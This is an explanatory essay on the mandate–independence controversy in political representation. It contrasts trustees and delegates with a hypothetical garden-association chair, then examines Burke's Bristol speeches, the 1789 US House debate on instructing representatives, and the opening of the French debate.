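# Trustees, Delegates and the Mandate–Independence Controversy

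## What trustees, delegates and mandates are

The mandate–independence controversy is a dispute in political theory over what a representative should do when constituents want one thing and the representative thinks another would serve them better. Most of the literature concerns members of parliaments, but a smaller, invented case involves the same conflict. An association of 100 households owns a shared garden and elects a chair to act for it. When a buyer makes an offer for the garden, 70 households vote against selling, but the chair signs a consent to the sale anyway.

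The chair is the representative, and the households are the represented, the people on whose behalf a representative acts. The represented are usually called constituents when they form an electoral district. The households' vote is an instruction, an express direction on how the representative is to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* takes a simple definition from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, that to represent is to "make present again". The households are not in the room when the buyer brings out the contract. The chair is there for them, and the dispute is about how she should do the job.

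### Delegates and trustees

A delegate is a representative who does what the represented want, whatever she herself thinks best. A delegate in the chair's place would refuse to sign, even if she were certain that the price was excellent. A trustee acts on her own judgement of what is best. Suppose the chair signs because she has read a surveyor's report and believes that the garden wall will soon collapse and that repairs would cost more than the households can raise. She is then acting as a trustee, since she claims only that the sale is good for the households, not that they want it. A chair who signs because the buyer has bribed her is neither a trustee nor a delegate, since both act for the represented.

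The two types rest on a distinction between wishes, which are what the represented say they want, and interests, which are what would be good for them. The 70 votes are evidence of a wish, and the state of the wall bears on an interest. The distinction is not always this clear, because some theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, understand people's best interests in terms of their expressed preferences, while others appeal to an objective standard. If preferences determine what is good for people, the chair has few grounds for opposing the vote. If an objective standard does, she may be right and the 70 households wrong, but she still has to show it, because a household may value the garden for reasons that no surveyor can price.

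The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (1968) sets out the attractions of both views in its article on representation. Democratic theorists wanted the public to have a share in policy so that the government would do what people wanted, or at least refrain from what they did not want. Writers on the other side pointed to voters' ignorance of the facts, their selfishness and their hasty decisions. In the garden case, a defender of the chair might say that hardly any households had read the surveyor's report. A critic might answer that the garden belongs to the households, and that a chair who can overrule 70 votes whenever she feels well informed has little reason to hold a vote.

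Few people hold either view without limits. A chair might use her own discretion over hedges and benches but ask the households before doing anything new. She might act as she thinks they would want until they tell her otherwise, and then obey. Or she might follow her own judgement on everything except her campaign promises. Political scientists use the word "politico" for a legislator who describes acting sometimes as a trustee and sometimes as a delegate. In *Modes of Political Representation*, Andeweg and Thomassen (2005) summarize politicos as legislators who answer "it depends" when asked whether they follow their voters.

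An observer can tell a trustee from a delegate only when the representative disagrees with the people represented. Had the chair agreed with the 70 households, she would have refused to sign in either role. The same difficulty arises in legislatures. The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences notes that a member may vote as the district wishes without trying to find out what it wants, simply because the member shares its attitudes. It also warns that the labels were not standard when it appeared. Some writers had swapped "trustee" and "delegate", and others wrote "agent" or "ambassador" instead, so readers of the older literature have to check how each author uses the terms.

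### Imperative and free mandates

"Delegate" and "trustee" describe how a representative acts, or ought to act, while the two kinds of mandate concern the rules under which the representative acts. An imperative mandate is a legal rule or practice under which instructions bind the representative. The association would have one if its statutes obliged the chair to carry out every vote of the households. A free mandate is a legal rule that no instruction binds the representative. A chair with a free mandate may still act as a delegate because she thinks it right to obey the households, and one with an imperative mandate may break the rule and act on her own judgement.

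Andeweg and Thomassen note that most Western democracies abolished legally binding, or "imperative", mandates long ago. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, lists Italy, France, Germany, Spain and Moldova among the countries whose constitutions prohibit them, in its *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives*. According to Vučković (2016), in *The nature of the mandate of members of the Parliamentary Assembly*, a report for the Council of Europe's assembly, national parliamentarians in member states are not legally bound by promises they made before the election, instructions from voters after it, or orders from their party.

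In practice, a party can suspend or expel a member who votes against the party line. Vučković describes the result as a kind of "imperative mandate" in parliaments where the law forbids one. The pressure comes from the party rather than from the people the member was elected to represent.

### Duty, punishment and the buyer

A case like the garden raises three questions: what the chair owes the households, what the households may do to a chair who disobeys, and whether the buyer may rely on the chair's signature. The answers can differ, but people who argue about such cases tend to assume that one answer settles the others.

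Theories of delegates and trustees address what the chair owes, which her election does not settle. Her election gives her the standing to act for the association, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an account of how someone came to hold an office contains no standard for judging how well that person behaves in it. The households may have elected her to carry out their votes or to spare them the trouble of voting, and the fact that she won does not show which.

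Andeweg and Thomassen divide controls on a representative into those that come before she acts, such as screening candidates or drawing up a contract, and those that come afterwards, such as reporting requirements and, in the last resort, ending the relationship. The households could have refused to elect anyone who would not promise to keep the garden. Now they can demand an explanation and vote the chair out. Theorists use the word "accountability" for both giving an account and suffering a penalty, though one can happen without the other.

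You can't reliably tell whether a representative did her duty from whether she was punished. The households might dismiss a chair who did exactly what she ought to have done, and a chair who was about to retire anyway might betray them without being punished. Duty and punishment can differ widely in parliaments, where a member with a free mandate breaks no law by defying the party but may still suffer for it. Vučković gives an example from November 2015, when critics challenged the credentials of the British delegation to the Council of Europe's assembly. They objected that three Conservative members had lost their places on it, after the Prime Minister intervened, for failing to follow the government's line in a House of Commons vote.

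The buyer is a third party, someone outside the relation between the chair and the households who must decide whether to rely on what she does. Suppose the chair owed the households obedience and broke that duty by signing. One possible buyer sat at the back of the meeting and heard the count. Another lives in a different town and has read a notice in which the association announced that its chair signs contracts on its behalf. Nobody told him about the vote, and he had no reason to suspect one. The chair's wrong against the households is the same in both cases, but the buyer from out of town has a much better case for holding them to the sale, because they led him to trust her signature. Lawyers call the basis of his case apparent authority, which is power to bind a principal (here, the households) that rests on a third party's reasonable belief, traceable to the principal, that the agent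 is authorized.

Conversely, a duty to use one's judgement does not bring with it the power to sell. Suppose the chair owed the households her best judgement and no obedience, and signed after long and honest thought. If the association's statutes allow only a full meeting to sell land, a buyer who has read them still has no good reason to rely on her signature.

The buyer's belief in that power does not create it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an account by the philosopher Wendy Salkin of people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group that never chose them. On her account, this treatment gives them influence over the audience but does not authorize them, because authorization requires a conscious grant of power. If the buyer takes the most talkative neighbour for the association's spokesman, that neighbour gains influence over the buyer but no authority to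 speak for the association.

Punishing the chair does not settle whether the buyer's contract is valid. If the households dismiss her the next morning, they still need to know whether it holds. She also remains the chair until they remove her, even if a court sets the contract aside.

### Focus and style

The chair has only the 100 households to consider, but a member of parliament has both a district and a country, so we need a further distinction. The style of representation concerns whose judgement a representative follows, and this is where delegates and trustees differ. The focus of representation concerns whose good the representative pursues, the district's or the nation's. The two are logically independent, and the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences notes that this was often missed in the older polemics.

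To see the combinations, suppose the association is one of twelve in a town, all twelve chairs sit on the town council, and the council must decide whether to build a road across the garden. The households now correspond to the district, and the town to the nation.

- Delegate, district focus: the households vote against the road because they would lose the garden, and the chair opposes it on the council because they told her to.
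- Trustee, district focus: the households vote against the road, but the chair thinks that the compensation would be worth more to them than the garden, and supports it for their sake.
- Delegate, nation focus: the households decide that the town needs the road more than they need the garden, and vote for it. The chair privately thinks the road useless and supports it as instructed.
- Trustee, nation focus: the households vote against the road. The chair agrees that they would be worse off with it, judges that the town as a whole would gain, and supports it.

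Both trustees defy the same instruction and cast the same vote. The district-minded trustee thinks the households are mistaken about their own good, while the town-minded one thinks they are right about it but that it should give way to the good of the town. An objection to one trustee may therefore not apply to the other. Edmund Burke, whose 1774 speech at Bristol is the best-known defence of the trustee, argued both for using his own judgement and for serving the interest of the whole nation, which is one reason later writers so often treated the two together.

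### What a group wants

All of this assumes that the chair knows what the households want, but a group's wishes have to be counted, and the result depends on how and when that is done. If 70 of the 100 households vote against the sale, the result is clear. If only 30 households come to the meeting and 21 vote against, the share is still 70 per cent, but the chair has heard from fewer than a third of the households. The question matters too. "Shall we sell the garden?" may draw a different answer from "Shall we sell the garden or pay for a new wall?" Before the Second World War, American pollsters asked several times, in differing words, whether members of Congress should vote as their districts wished or as they themselves judged best. *The Role of the Representative* (Eulau, Wahlke and colleagues, 1959) reports that 61, 63 and 66 per cent chose the district's wishes in three of the polls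 and only 37 per cent in a fourth, though the figures alone do not prove that the wording caused the gap. Opinion is also harder to measure in a large constituency. The chair can knock on 100 doors, but a congressional district in the 1960s held about 400,000 people, and a reliable survey of one district took nearly as many respondents as a survey of the whole country, about 2,000, according to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences. A legislator who sincerely tries to obey the district may therefore misread it and appear to ignore it. People also change their minds. Representation by delegates, as Andeweg and Thomassen describe it in its pure form, assumes that voters have stable preferences of their own and that everyone can foresee the agenda. If the buyer doubles his offer a month after the vote, the chair has only an instruction about the old price.

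## Burke against binding instructions, 1774–1780

For his first nine years in the House of Commons, Edmund Burke sat for Wendover, where the voters were Lord Verney's tenants and voted as Verney told them, according to the editor's introduction to Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. In 1774 Verney ran into financial trouble and could not offer Burke the seat again. Burke was by then the leading speaker of the Rockingham Whigs, an aristocratic opposition group that thought it unwise to tax the American colonies. Bristol's voters had reason to want such a member because the city depended largely on trade with America and the West Indies.

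Underdown's *Bristol and Burke* (1961) puts Bristol's electorate at about 5,000, the third largest in the kingdom. The city elected two members, and its politicians were arguing about instructions before Burke arrived. Henry Cruger, a merchant from New York, led the local radicals, whose Independent Society drew most of its support from artisans. Latimer's *The Annals of Bristol in the Eighteenth Century* records that in January 1772 Cruger joined in inviting John Wilkes, the best-known champion of popular liberty, to the city. The society tried to instruct the two sitting members, Lord Clare and Matthew Brickdale, to vote for the reform of Parliament. Neither satisfied the society, which soon afterwards adopted Cruger to stand against them.

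The radicals considered Burke as a second candidate and then refused to endorse him. He entered the contest only because Clare withdrew after the first day of voting, 7 October 1774. Two merchants, Richard Champion and Joseph Harford, persuaded the sheriffs to accept Burke's name on the second day and sent to Yorkshire for him. After 23 days of public voting, Cruger had 3,565 votes, Burke 2,707, Brickdale 2,456 and Clare 283, so Cruger and Burke won the seats.

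On 3 November both winners thanked the crowd. Cruger declared "that the electors have a right to instruct their members" and said he would feel bound to accept their directions. Burke replied that he wished his colleague had passed over the subject, but that he now owed the electors an explanation of his own view. He does not seem to have given them one earlier. Underdown knows of only one speech by Burke during the campaign, which dealt with America and left out the other disputed points of Cruger's programme. The electors had some warning, because his rivals' supporters had stressed his quarrel with the radicals. Burke could fairly say that he had never promised to obey the electors' instructions, but his election does not show that they knowingly chose a member who wouldn't.

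### The arguments of 1774

Before attacking instructions, Burke conceded that a representative should stay in the closest communication with constituents, give great weight to their wishes, and always put their interest before his own. He should give up his rest and pleasures for them, but not his judgement. Burke held that this judgement was a trust from Providence which the representative also owed to his constituents, and that he betrayed them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. This argument assumes that voters chose the representative for his judgement, and Cruger's supporters could answer that they had chosen a member to carry out their own judgement.

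Burke held that legislation requires reason and judgement, so a harmful law stays harmful however many people favour it. He granted that if government were a matter of will, the constituents' will ought to prevail over the member's. His argument needs two more premises: that public questions have better and worse answers whatever people want, and that an instruction expresses only an inclination. The second premise is hard to defend. If the 70 households had read the surveyor's report on the garden wall, argued over it for a week and then voted against the sale, their instruction would be a judgement too, and the chair would have to show that hers was better. The first premise holds for whether the wall will collapse, but less clearly for whether a garden is worth having. If the worth of a garden is a matter of will, then by Burke's own concession the households should decide.

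**Burke objected that binding instructions settle a member's vote before the debate.** He asked what sort of reason it could be "in which the determination precedes the discussion". The objection matters only if debate sometimes improves a member's vote, and Burke's own years as member for Bristol offer few examples. Lord North, the prime minister, usually had a majority of 100 to 150. In early 1775 Parliament quietly shelved petitions against North's American policy from Bristol and other large towns, although Burke pleaded for them, and his speech in March proposing conciliation changed nothing. Underdown describes Burke as a sort of opposition whip. Still, a debate can bring out a fact that ought to change a vote, and a member under strict orders cannot act on it. The best reply is that constituents can give looser orders. They can tell a member to oppose a bill unless a particular fact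 turns out to be false, or they can instruct him after the debate. Burke's stated target was the mandate that a member must obey "blindly and implicitly", which does not include conditional instructions.

**Those who decide would be far from those who hear the arguments.** Even if constituents waited for the debate before instructing their member, one set of people would deliberate and another would decide, "perhaps three hundred miles" away. Latimer gives the usual pace of a post chaise as thirty miles a day, so at that pace news would take ten days to arrive. Burke assumed that the important facts come out at Westminster and are hard to convey to people elsewhere. That was true of many facts, but others came from Bristol. Soon after the election six merchants wrote to tell him that a clause in the Corn Law of 1773 put a heavy duty on Indian corn, and he got Parliament to amend it. Underdown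 thinks the merchants were in closer touch with opinion overseas than the ministry was. Distance is a reason for members to report back quickly and fully. The objection weakens as communication improves, but it does not disappear, because someone who has heard an argument tested knows more than someone who has read a summary of it.

**Parliament serves one nation.** Burke described Parliament as the deliberative assembly of one nation with one interest, not "a Congress of Ambassadors from different and hostile interests". The man Bristol elects is therefore a member of Parliament rather than a member of Bristol. If his constituents want something evidently opposed to the good of everyone else, he should be no more willing than any other member to help them get it. This argument assumes that the nation has a single interest, which members can find and will pursue if nobody instructs them.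 Yet near the end of the same speech, Burke called the nation's interests "various, multiform, and intricate" and asked members to reconcile them "if possible". Where members cannot reconcile them, Bristol needs someone to argue its case before the other members weigh it.

The argument also bears only on the focus of representation, not its style, since Bristol could instruct its member to put the nation first. Burke would have to add that members are more likely to put the nation first unprompted than constituents are to instruct them to do so. He doesn't establish this in the speech, though it may be true.

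**The law imposes no binding mandate.** Burke called such mandates "utterly unknown to the laws of this land" and thought they rested on a mistake about the whole constitution. If he was right, members had a free mandate. Cruger could have accepted that and kept his position, since he had said he would *feel* bound. To refute him, Burke needed another premise, that a member has no duty to obey where the law imposes none. He could hardly base this premise on the law, because he had just said that a member's conscience does not come from the law or the constitution. Laws can also change, and in 1789 American congressmen had to decide whether to write a right of instruction into theirs.

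Much of Burke's case depends on Parliament being an assembly. The chair who signs away the garden didn't hear a debate that the households missed, and she isn't responsible for a wider nation. The objections about timing, distance and the national interest therefore give her little support. She has to rely on the claim that the sale is a question for judgement and that her judgement is better than the 70 households'.

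### Unattached interests and virtual representation

Burke could reject Bristol's opinions and still claim to serve Bristol because he thought of an interest as a fact about the world. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, describes such interests as "unattached". On her reading, Burke recognized a few broad, fairly fixed and mostly economic interests, such as the mercantile, the agricultural and the professional, and thought that each place had just one. A farming county shares in the agricultural interest, but that interest does not belong to the farmers, and they cannot change it by changing their minds. A member who has never farmed might therefore understand it better than they do.

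Burke also held that every well-ordered society has a "natural aristocracy", whose members are fit to find out what is good for the nation and to enact it. *The Avatars of Virtual Representation* (Pârvu 2010) cites Pitkin's inference that Burke saw elections only as a way of finding these people, and that any other method would do if it found them equally well. In virtual representation, a member represents people who did not elect him because he shares their interest. Birmingham elected no members, but it lived by trade, as Bristol did, so on Burke's view the members for Bristol represented it too. In a 1792 letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe, which Pârvu quotes, Burke defined virtual representation as requiring a "communion of interests" and a sympathy in feelings and desires between those who act and the people in whose name they act. He thought it in many cases better than representation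 by one's own member, because people may choose the wrong man but are rarely mistaken about a common interest.

The theory fits Bristol itself poorly. Merchants in Bristol and in the Irish ports all belonged to the mercantile interest, yet when Irish merchants sought a share of the colonial trade, Bristol's merchants fought to keep them out. Interests also conflicted within Bristol. Its creditors opposed a bill that would have helped debtors, and in 1780 Burke called the city "greatly divided". If a place has several interests, the theory does not determine which one a member should serve, and if he chooses between them he favours some constituents over others.

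Burke saw that virtual representation failed people whom the law kept from voting. In his letter to Langrishe, he argued for giving Irish Catholics the vote and wrote that virtual representation "cannot have a long or sure existence" unless it has some basis in actual elections. Birmingham could rely on Bristol because traders there had elected a member. Catholics had elected nobody, and their opponents held power over them, so nobody in the assembly shared their interest or felt as they did. Pârvu finds it ironic that Burke played down the tie between voter and member when he addressed his own electors, but insisted on its importance when he wrote about people who had no vote.

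As Pitkin describes it, Burke's theory also gives constituents no way to show their member that he is wrong about their interest. If Bristol's interest does not depend on what Bristol wants, complaints from Bristol do not prove that he has misjudged it, and he may go on misjudging it in good faith. Pitkin's own account also includes objective interests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds her specification of them inadequate.

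### The record he defended in 1780

Burke returned to Bristol in August 1780, shortly before a general election, and answered his critics at the Guildhall on 6 September. The printed text, *A Speech of Edmund Burke, Esq. at the Guildhall, in Bristol*, deals with four complaints: that he neglected his constituents and seldom visited them, and that he had taken the wrong side on Irish trade, imprisonment for debt and the Roman Catholics.

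Burke visited Bristol in 1775 and 1776 and then stayed away for four years. His excuse was that he lived a hundred miles off, came home from each session exhausted, and had been doing the city's business at the Treasury and the Admiralty, often more like a ship-broker than a member of Parliament. He admitted, however, that he had sometimes had time to come. While Bristol was celebrating victories in the American war, which he thought ruinous, he "could not bring [his] mind" to face the city. His reluctance was understandable, but he fell short of the standard he had set in 1774, when he said that a representative should live in "the most unreserved communication" with constituents. A trustee who claims the right to overrule people has all the more reason to hear them out and explain himself.

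#### Irish trade

British law treated Ireland almost as a foreign country for trade. In 1778 Burke supported proposals to relax the restrictions, which Bristol's merchants opposed because they feared for their share of the colonial trade. Their Society of Merchant Venturers held meetings, sent petitions and deputations to Parliament, and wrote to every city and borough in the kingdom. Even Harford, who had helped nominate Burke, was among the critics. Underdown reports that Burke declined to come and face them and instead wrote letters lecturing them on the moral issues.

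"I did not obey your instructions", Burke told his constituents at the Guildhall. He said that he had maintained "your interest, against your opinions", and that he owed attention only to the opinions that he and they must hold "five years hence". By his account, the concessions of 1778 were too mangled to be useful, and a further attempt the next year failed because popular unease frightened the minister. The Irish then raised forty thousand armed men without the Crown's commission and cut off commerce with Britain, and Parliament panicked and granted everything it had previously refused.

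These events count somewhat in Burke's favour. The merchants did not keep the restrictions they had fought for, so obeying them would not have secured what they wanted. But whether an earlier and more generous concession would have kept Ireland quiet is a guess, and it came from Burke, whose own conduct was in question. A more general weakness of the test of later opinion is that nobody can apply it on the day of the vote. A foolish member can appeal to what voters will think in five years as easily as a wise one, and the law will have passed before those voters can answer. The editor of the 1774 speech thinks one may well believe that Burke was right on the issues and his constituents wrong, and Underdown judges him ahead of his time. Both are verdicts on his policies, which could have been sound even if he had no right to impose them.

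#### Imprisonment for debt

In 1780 the law allowed a creditor to have a debtor locked up indefinitely. Lord Beauchamp brought in a bill that year to give the decision to a judge, and Bristol petitioned against it, arguing that it would encourage fraud and weaken credit. Burke supported the bill, but he presented the petition, by his own account, with a more than usual recommendation. He also got the Solicitor General to write an explanation of the bill, attended the committee hoping to meet each objection, and asked Beauchamp to put the bill off for a week. The Speaker then fell ill, which extended the delay to a fortnight, and anti-Catholic riots in London stopped the bill.

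This episode best shows what Burke meant by giving constituents' wishes "great weight". Bristol's petition did not change his mind, but responding to it took him time and effort and, as it turned out, led to the loss of the bill. He told the meeting that he regretted the delay, and that he could not lament it enough if even one man had spent a year in prison because of it. His courtesy to the petitioners had harmed imprisoned debtors, who by his report numbered nearly three thousand at the last count.

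#### Catholic relief

An Act of 1699 imposed perpetual imprisonment on priests who said mass and Catholics who taught, and let the nearest Protestant relation take a Catholic's estate. Parliament removed these penalties in 1778. When Lord George Gordon's followers rioted in June 1780 and petitioners demanded that the penalties be restored, Burke worked to have the Commons refuse. Critics in Bristol said that Parliament had acted too hastily and that Catholics were enemies of liberty. Burke claimed that no more than four or five people in the city had signed the petition, so he may have been defying fewer constituents on this issue than on Ireland.

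His defence on this point differs in kind from his argument about Ireland, because it does not require the member to understand the constituents' interest better than they do. He told the meeting that voters could give a member no commission "to wrong or oppress" anybody. Even if persecuting Catholics were good for Bristol, and its voters knew it, they would have no right to order their member to do it, because they had no right to do it themselves. A conscientious delegate could say the same. If the households voted to have their chair poison a neighbour's dog, she could refuse without claiming to know better than they did what was good for them.

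Burke applied this reasoning to all his disputes with Bristol, naming Irish trade and the debt laws among them. It fits the debt laws fairly well, since he argued that they let a creditor judge his own case. It needs more support on Irish trade, because he would have to show that the restrictions wronged the Irish as well as being unwise. If he cannot show a wrong, he is again claiming that he knew Bristol's interest better than its voters did.

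Burke also warned about who would stand for election if voters punished independence. Members who had learned to be servile to the people, he said, would never be bold against the Crown, which had more to offer them. He assumed that a man who was servile to one master would be servile to the next. A radical could reply that a member whom voters hold to clear instructions has a strong reason to refuse the Crown's favours, and the Independent Society's programme did call for keeping government pensioners and contractors out of Parliament. Yet Underdown reports that Cruger, the Society's leader, received an annual government pension of £500 while he sat for Bristol. One such case does not establish Burke's general claim, but it shows that a promise to obey the voters did not guarantee that a member would refuse the Crown's favours.

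### Why he lost the seat

The friends who filled the Guildhall approved Burke's conduct and asked him to stand again. He polled so badly on the first day that they unanimously advised him to withdraw, which he did on 9 September. Read alone, the speeches may suggest that constituents punished a trustee who had defied them. The editor of the 1774 speech takes a similar view, writing that the discontent Burke had caused made it obvious he could not win. ECPPEC, a Newcastle University project on historical elections, puts more weight on his party allegiance, since his aristocratic Whiggism was unpopular in Bristol.

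Underdown thinks Burke lost Bristol in 1780 mainly because of poor organization. Burke never tried to work with Cruger at Westminster or to keep up a joint electoral organization with him in Bristol, though he had needed Cruger's strength before. Clifford, in *Burke's Loss at Bristol Reviewed in the Light of New Sources*, describes Burke as entering office in the wake of Cruger's success. In 1780 Burke had no effective election committee, while all three of his opponents were well-known local men and two of them were running together. The war had made opposition look unpatriotic and had impoverished or bankrupted many of Burke's chief supporters. Constituents also missed the patronage that Clare had brought them as a supporter of the government. The quarrels over Ireland, debtors and Catholics, in Underdown's words, "merely put the issue beyond doubt".

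Cruger's result supports this reading. He had promised to accept the electors' directions, yet in 1780 he lost heavily to Brickdale and Sir Henry Lippincott. The comparison is imperfect because Burke's supporters contributed to Cruger's defeat by abstaining, but a candidate who accepted instructions could evidently still lose at Bristol that year. Although Burke's independence made him enemies, including merchants who had once backed him, the evidence does not show that he would have kept the seat by obeying them.

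After the defeat, Lord Rockingham found Burke a seat at Malton, a borough Rockingham controlled, and Burke sat there until he retired in 1794. Underdown observes that Burke had been largely a free agent in such boroughs because his patrons' opinions were close to his own. At Malton he no longer had to persuade 5,000 voters, but he had to stay on good terms with Rockingham.

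## Binding instructions in America and France, from 1789

Twelve years before Henry Cruger told Bristol's electors that they could instruct him, the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau had made a more radical argument. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he wrote that a people's deputies are only its agents, or "stewards" in Standard Ebooks' English text of the chapter, *Deputies or Representatives*.

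Rousseau believed that a law declares the general will, the will of the whole people for their common good, and that nobody can will something on another's behalf. On any question the deputies' will is either the same as the people's or different, and "there is no intermediate possibility". Deputies may therefore prepare a law, but it is void unless the people ratify it in person. He thought the English were free only while they were electing a Parliament, and became slaves as soon as they had elected it.

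On this view, the chair of the garden association could negotiate a draft contract with the buyer, but her signature would have no effect until the households approved the contract. Rousseau went further than the delegate theory, which counts the vote of a delegate who obeys the represented. He would not have accepted even an obedient deputy's vote as law. He allowed the government to represent the people in carrying out laws, so the chair could hire a gardener without calling a meeting.

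Rousseau admitted that he saw no way for a people to keep these rights unless its city was very small. His general will also belongs to the whole people, so it gives a single district no right to command its own member. In the American House of Representatives in 1789, John Page of Virginia made a case for instructing representatives in a large country. He said that every freeman would have a right to come and vote on the laws if that were practicable. Because the territory was too large, he argued, the people had agreed to let representatives exercise part of their authority, and refusing the people the power to instruct these agents denied them a right.

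This is the delegate theory at its strongest, because it concerns who has the right to decide and does not require the people to be wiser than their representatives. A chair cannot answer it by proving that the sale is a bargain, since the households may be entitled to turn down a bargain. She has to show that they authorized her to decide on the sale, not just to carry out their decision.

Some American states had already written a right to instruct representatives into their constitutions. Aedanus Burke of South Carolina (not Edmund Burke, the member for Bristol) told the House that Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and North Carolina recognized it "in express terms", according to Teaching American History's *Debates over the Bill of Rights in the First Congress*. He had earlier suggested that Maryland did too, but another member replied that its declaration secured only a right to petition.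 The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 also let the state recall its delegates to Congress at any time during their one-year term. The Venice Commission's *Rapport sur le mandat impératif et les pratiques similaires* (2009) cites this clause, which lapsed in 1788, as a survival of the imperative mandate.

Other Americans hoped to make instructions less necessary by choosing a different kind of representative. According to De Maio and Muzzio's *The will of the Community*, Melancton Smith, an opponent of the new federal constitution, told New York's ratifying convention in 1788 that representatives should be "a true picture of the people" and know their circumstances and wants. Alexander Hamilton rejected the idea that every interest in the community needed its own representatives.

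### The House debate of 15 August 1789

The House was debating the amendments that became the Bill of Rights. The draft protected free speech, a free press, and the people's right to assemble, "consult for their common good" and petition the government. Thomas Tucker of South Carolina moved to add "to instruct their Representatives". The University of Chicago Press' *Debate in House of Representatives* shows that members disagreed first about what those words would do.

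George Clymer of Pennsylvania thought that a constitutional right to instruct implied a duty to obey, which would make Congress "a mere passive machine". Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts disagreed, saying that a representative could still act as he pleased and the voters could refuse to re-elect him. Gerry believed that the people had a right to bind their representatives, but he did not think that this amendment declared it. James Madison, who had brought the amendments forward, opposed the motion on either reading. He argued that the freedoms of speech, press and petition already allowed people to tell representatives what they want, and that a declaration that representatives had to conform was "not true".

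Gerry had already offered an answer to the first half of this. He argued that a declared right would encourage people to send instructions, which would inform the legislature because private citizens who watched public affairs closely knew things that busy members did not. On his account, the right would be useful even if representatives did not have to obey the instructions.

Roger Sherman of Connecticut argued that instructions are useless, because a member does not need one that agrees with his own view, and justice requires him to disregard one that contradicts his conviction. Sherman left out the member who is undecided or ought to change his mind. When 70 households vote to keep the garden, the chair learns how much they value it, which may be a good reason to think the sale is a mistake. But a supporter of binding instructions needs a further argument, because a member who obeys only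 when the instruction persuades him is treating it as advice.

Several speakers repeated Burke's complaint that orders make debate pointless. Thomas Hartley of Pennsylvania, who held that representation is "distinct from an agency", added that if every member came with instructions, these might vary so much that no majority would have orders to support the same thing. Suppose the twelve chairs on the town council must vote on a road. Five have orders to support a northern route, four a southern route and three no road at all. Nine of the twelve associations want a road, but no proposal can get seven votes, and no chair may move to a second choice. Constituents could avoid this by ranking the options in advance, but they would have to guess which options the council would consider.

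Gerry did not think instructions would obstruct the House. He said members without them could listen to the argument and join those whose instructions favoured a good measure. That is true when few members have instructions, but it does not help when most do.

**Hartley and Madison also denied that a district could speak for the nation.** Hartley doubted that the inhabitants of one district knew the interests of the Union better than an assembly drawn from every part of it. Gerry argued that an instruction from all the constituents would be the sovereign will, and that it was absurd to call the people sovereign while denying them the right to control their representatives. Madison replied that the people could change the constitution, but that until they did, "detached bodies" of them could not override it. He added that a district's ideas might contradict those of the whole people. Madison's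 argument was stronger than Gerry's on single districts, but he did not explain why the House should be free to ignore an instruction sent by most of them.

Hartley also distrusted instructions because parties obtained them when people's passions were high, and public opinion at such moments was often wrong. Page answered that a democracy exists to make laws that agree with public sentiment, and that people stop supporting laws that do not satisfy them. Gerry observed that the framers put checks in the constitution because they expected officials to go wrong too. Jeremiah Wadsworth of Connecticut said he had known representatives who disobeyed their instructions and won re-election, while people despised those who had obeyed against their own opinions. Wadsworth opposed instructions and gave no names or numbers, but his recollection is a reason to doubt that voters always want representatives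 to obey the instructions they give.

Some members also had practical worries. William Smith of South Carolina pointed out that members from distant states would get their instructions late, and might vote against them before they arrived. Theodore Sedgwick asked how anyone would find out what the majority wanted in a state as large as Massachusetts. Page said that many places already instructed their representatives without difficulty.

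The House, sitting as a committee, rejected Tucker's words by 41 votes to 10, though the 41 did not necessarily all think instructions improper. Madison told the House that he opposed any doubtful amendment because two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states would have to accept it. Samuel Livermore of New Hampshire said he was "not very anxious" whether the words went in. According to Gerry and Page, several state conventions had asked for the right to instruct. If they were correct, the House relied on its own judgement to deny its constituents that right.

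### Whether a disobedient vote counts

During the debate Madison asked whether a member could obey an order to violate the constitution, and whether he must sacrifice his judgement when he knew of dangers that his constituents did not. "Suppose he refuses, will his vote be the less valid", he asked, and would the community be free to ignore the resulting law? Madison took the answer to be no. He asked what sort of right it was to instruct a member who had a right to disregard the order, if the vote had the same effect whether or not he obeyed.

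Michael Stone of Maryland also opposed the amendment, but he disagreed with Madison about its effect. If the words became part of the constitution, Stone said, they would bind the representative "effectually". Any law would then be "of no force" if a majority of the House had instructions to the contrary. To find the law, judges would have to collect and examine instructions from all over the Union instead of looking in the code that Congress had passed. Stone concluded that the country would stop having a representative government and become a democracy in which the people made every law themselves, which he believed happened only in the Swiss cantons.

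Gerry rejected both positions. He had "no doubt" that a disobedient member's vote would bind the community as much as anyone else's, but he did not think this meant constituents had no right to instruct. He replied to Stone that the constitution already made the laws of Congress paramount over the laws and constitutions of the states, so those laws could also survive a conflict with instructions.

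Gerry was right to separate the two questions. Madison's argument depends on the premise that a right is meaningless unless violating it invalidates the act. The households in the garden case can have a right to the chair's obedience even if her signature remains valid, because they can still demand an explanation and dismiss her. Stone may nonetheless have been right about some versions of the amendment. A constitution can impose a duty on representatives or remove their power to act against instructions, and Tucker's four words did not specify which.

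Stone's test would also miss some disobedience that decides the result. Suppose 51 members vote and a bill passes by 30 to 21. Ten of the thirty had instructions to oppose it, and the other 41 had none. If the ten had obeyed, the bill would have failed by 20 to 31, but the law would remain valid under Stone's test because only ten members had instructions against it. A rule that cancelled each disobedient vote would catch this case, but it would require even more checking.

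Outsiders would have to do the checking. A merchant charged a new customs duty would have to find out what dozens of districts had told their members before he knew whether he owed it. This is a good reason to let a legislature's acts stand. It has less force in the garden case, where there was one vote at one meeting and one of the possible buyers was present.

### France, 1789–1791

French deputies in 1789 came from electoral districts called *bailliages*. The district assemblies drew up *cahiers*, or lists of grievances and requests, and in some cases gave their deputies binding mandates. Such mandates were an old European practice. According to the Venice Commission, towns in medieval León and Castile gave their deputies precise instructions on each agenda item and usually made them swear before a public officer to follow them. In the fifteenth century the monarchs began to specify in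 their summonses what powers deputies should bring, and the towns lost control of their deputies.

On 7 September 1789, 23 days after the vote in New York, the abbé Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès attacked imperative mandates in the French National Assembly. His speech appears in *Reprise de la discussion sur l'organisation du pouvoir législatif* (Sillery and Sieyès). The Assembly was debating whether the king should be able to block laws, and one proposal would have let him suspend a law and appeal to the people. Sieyès replied that such an appeal assumed the people had a will apart from the Assembly's.

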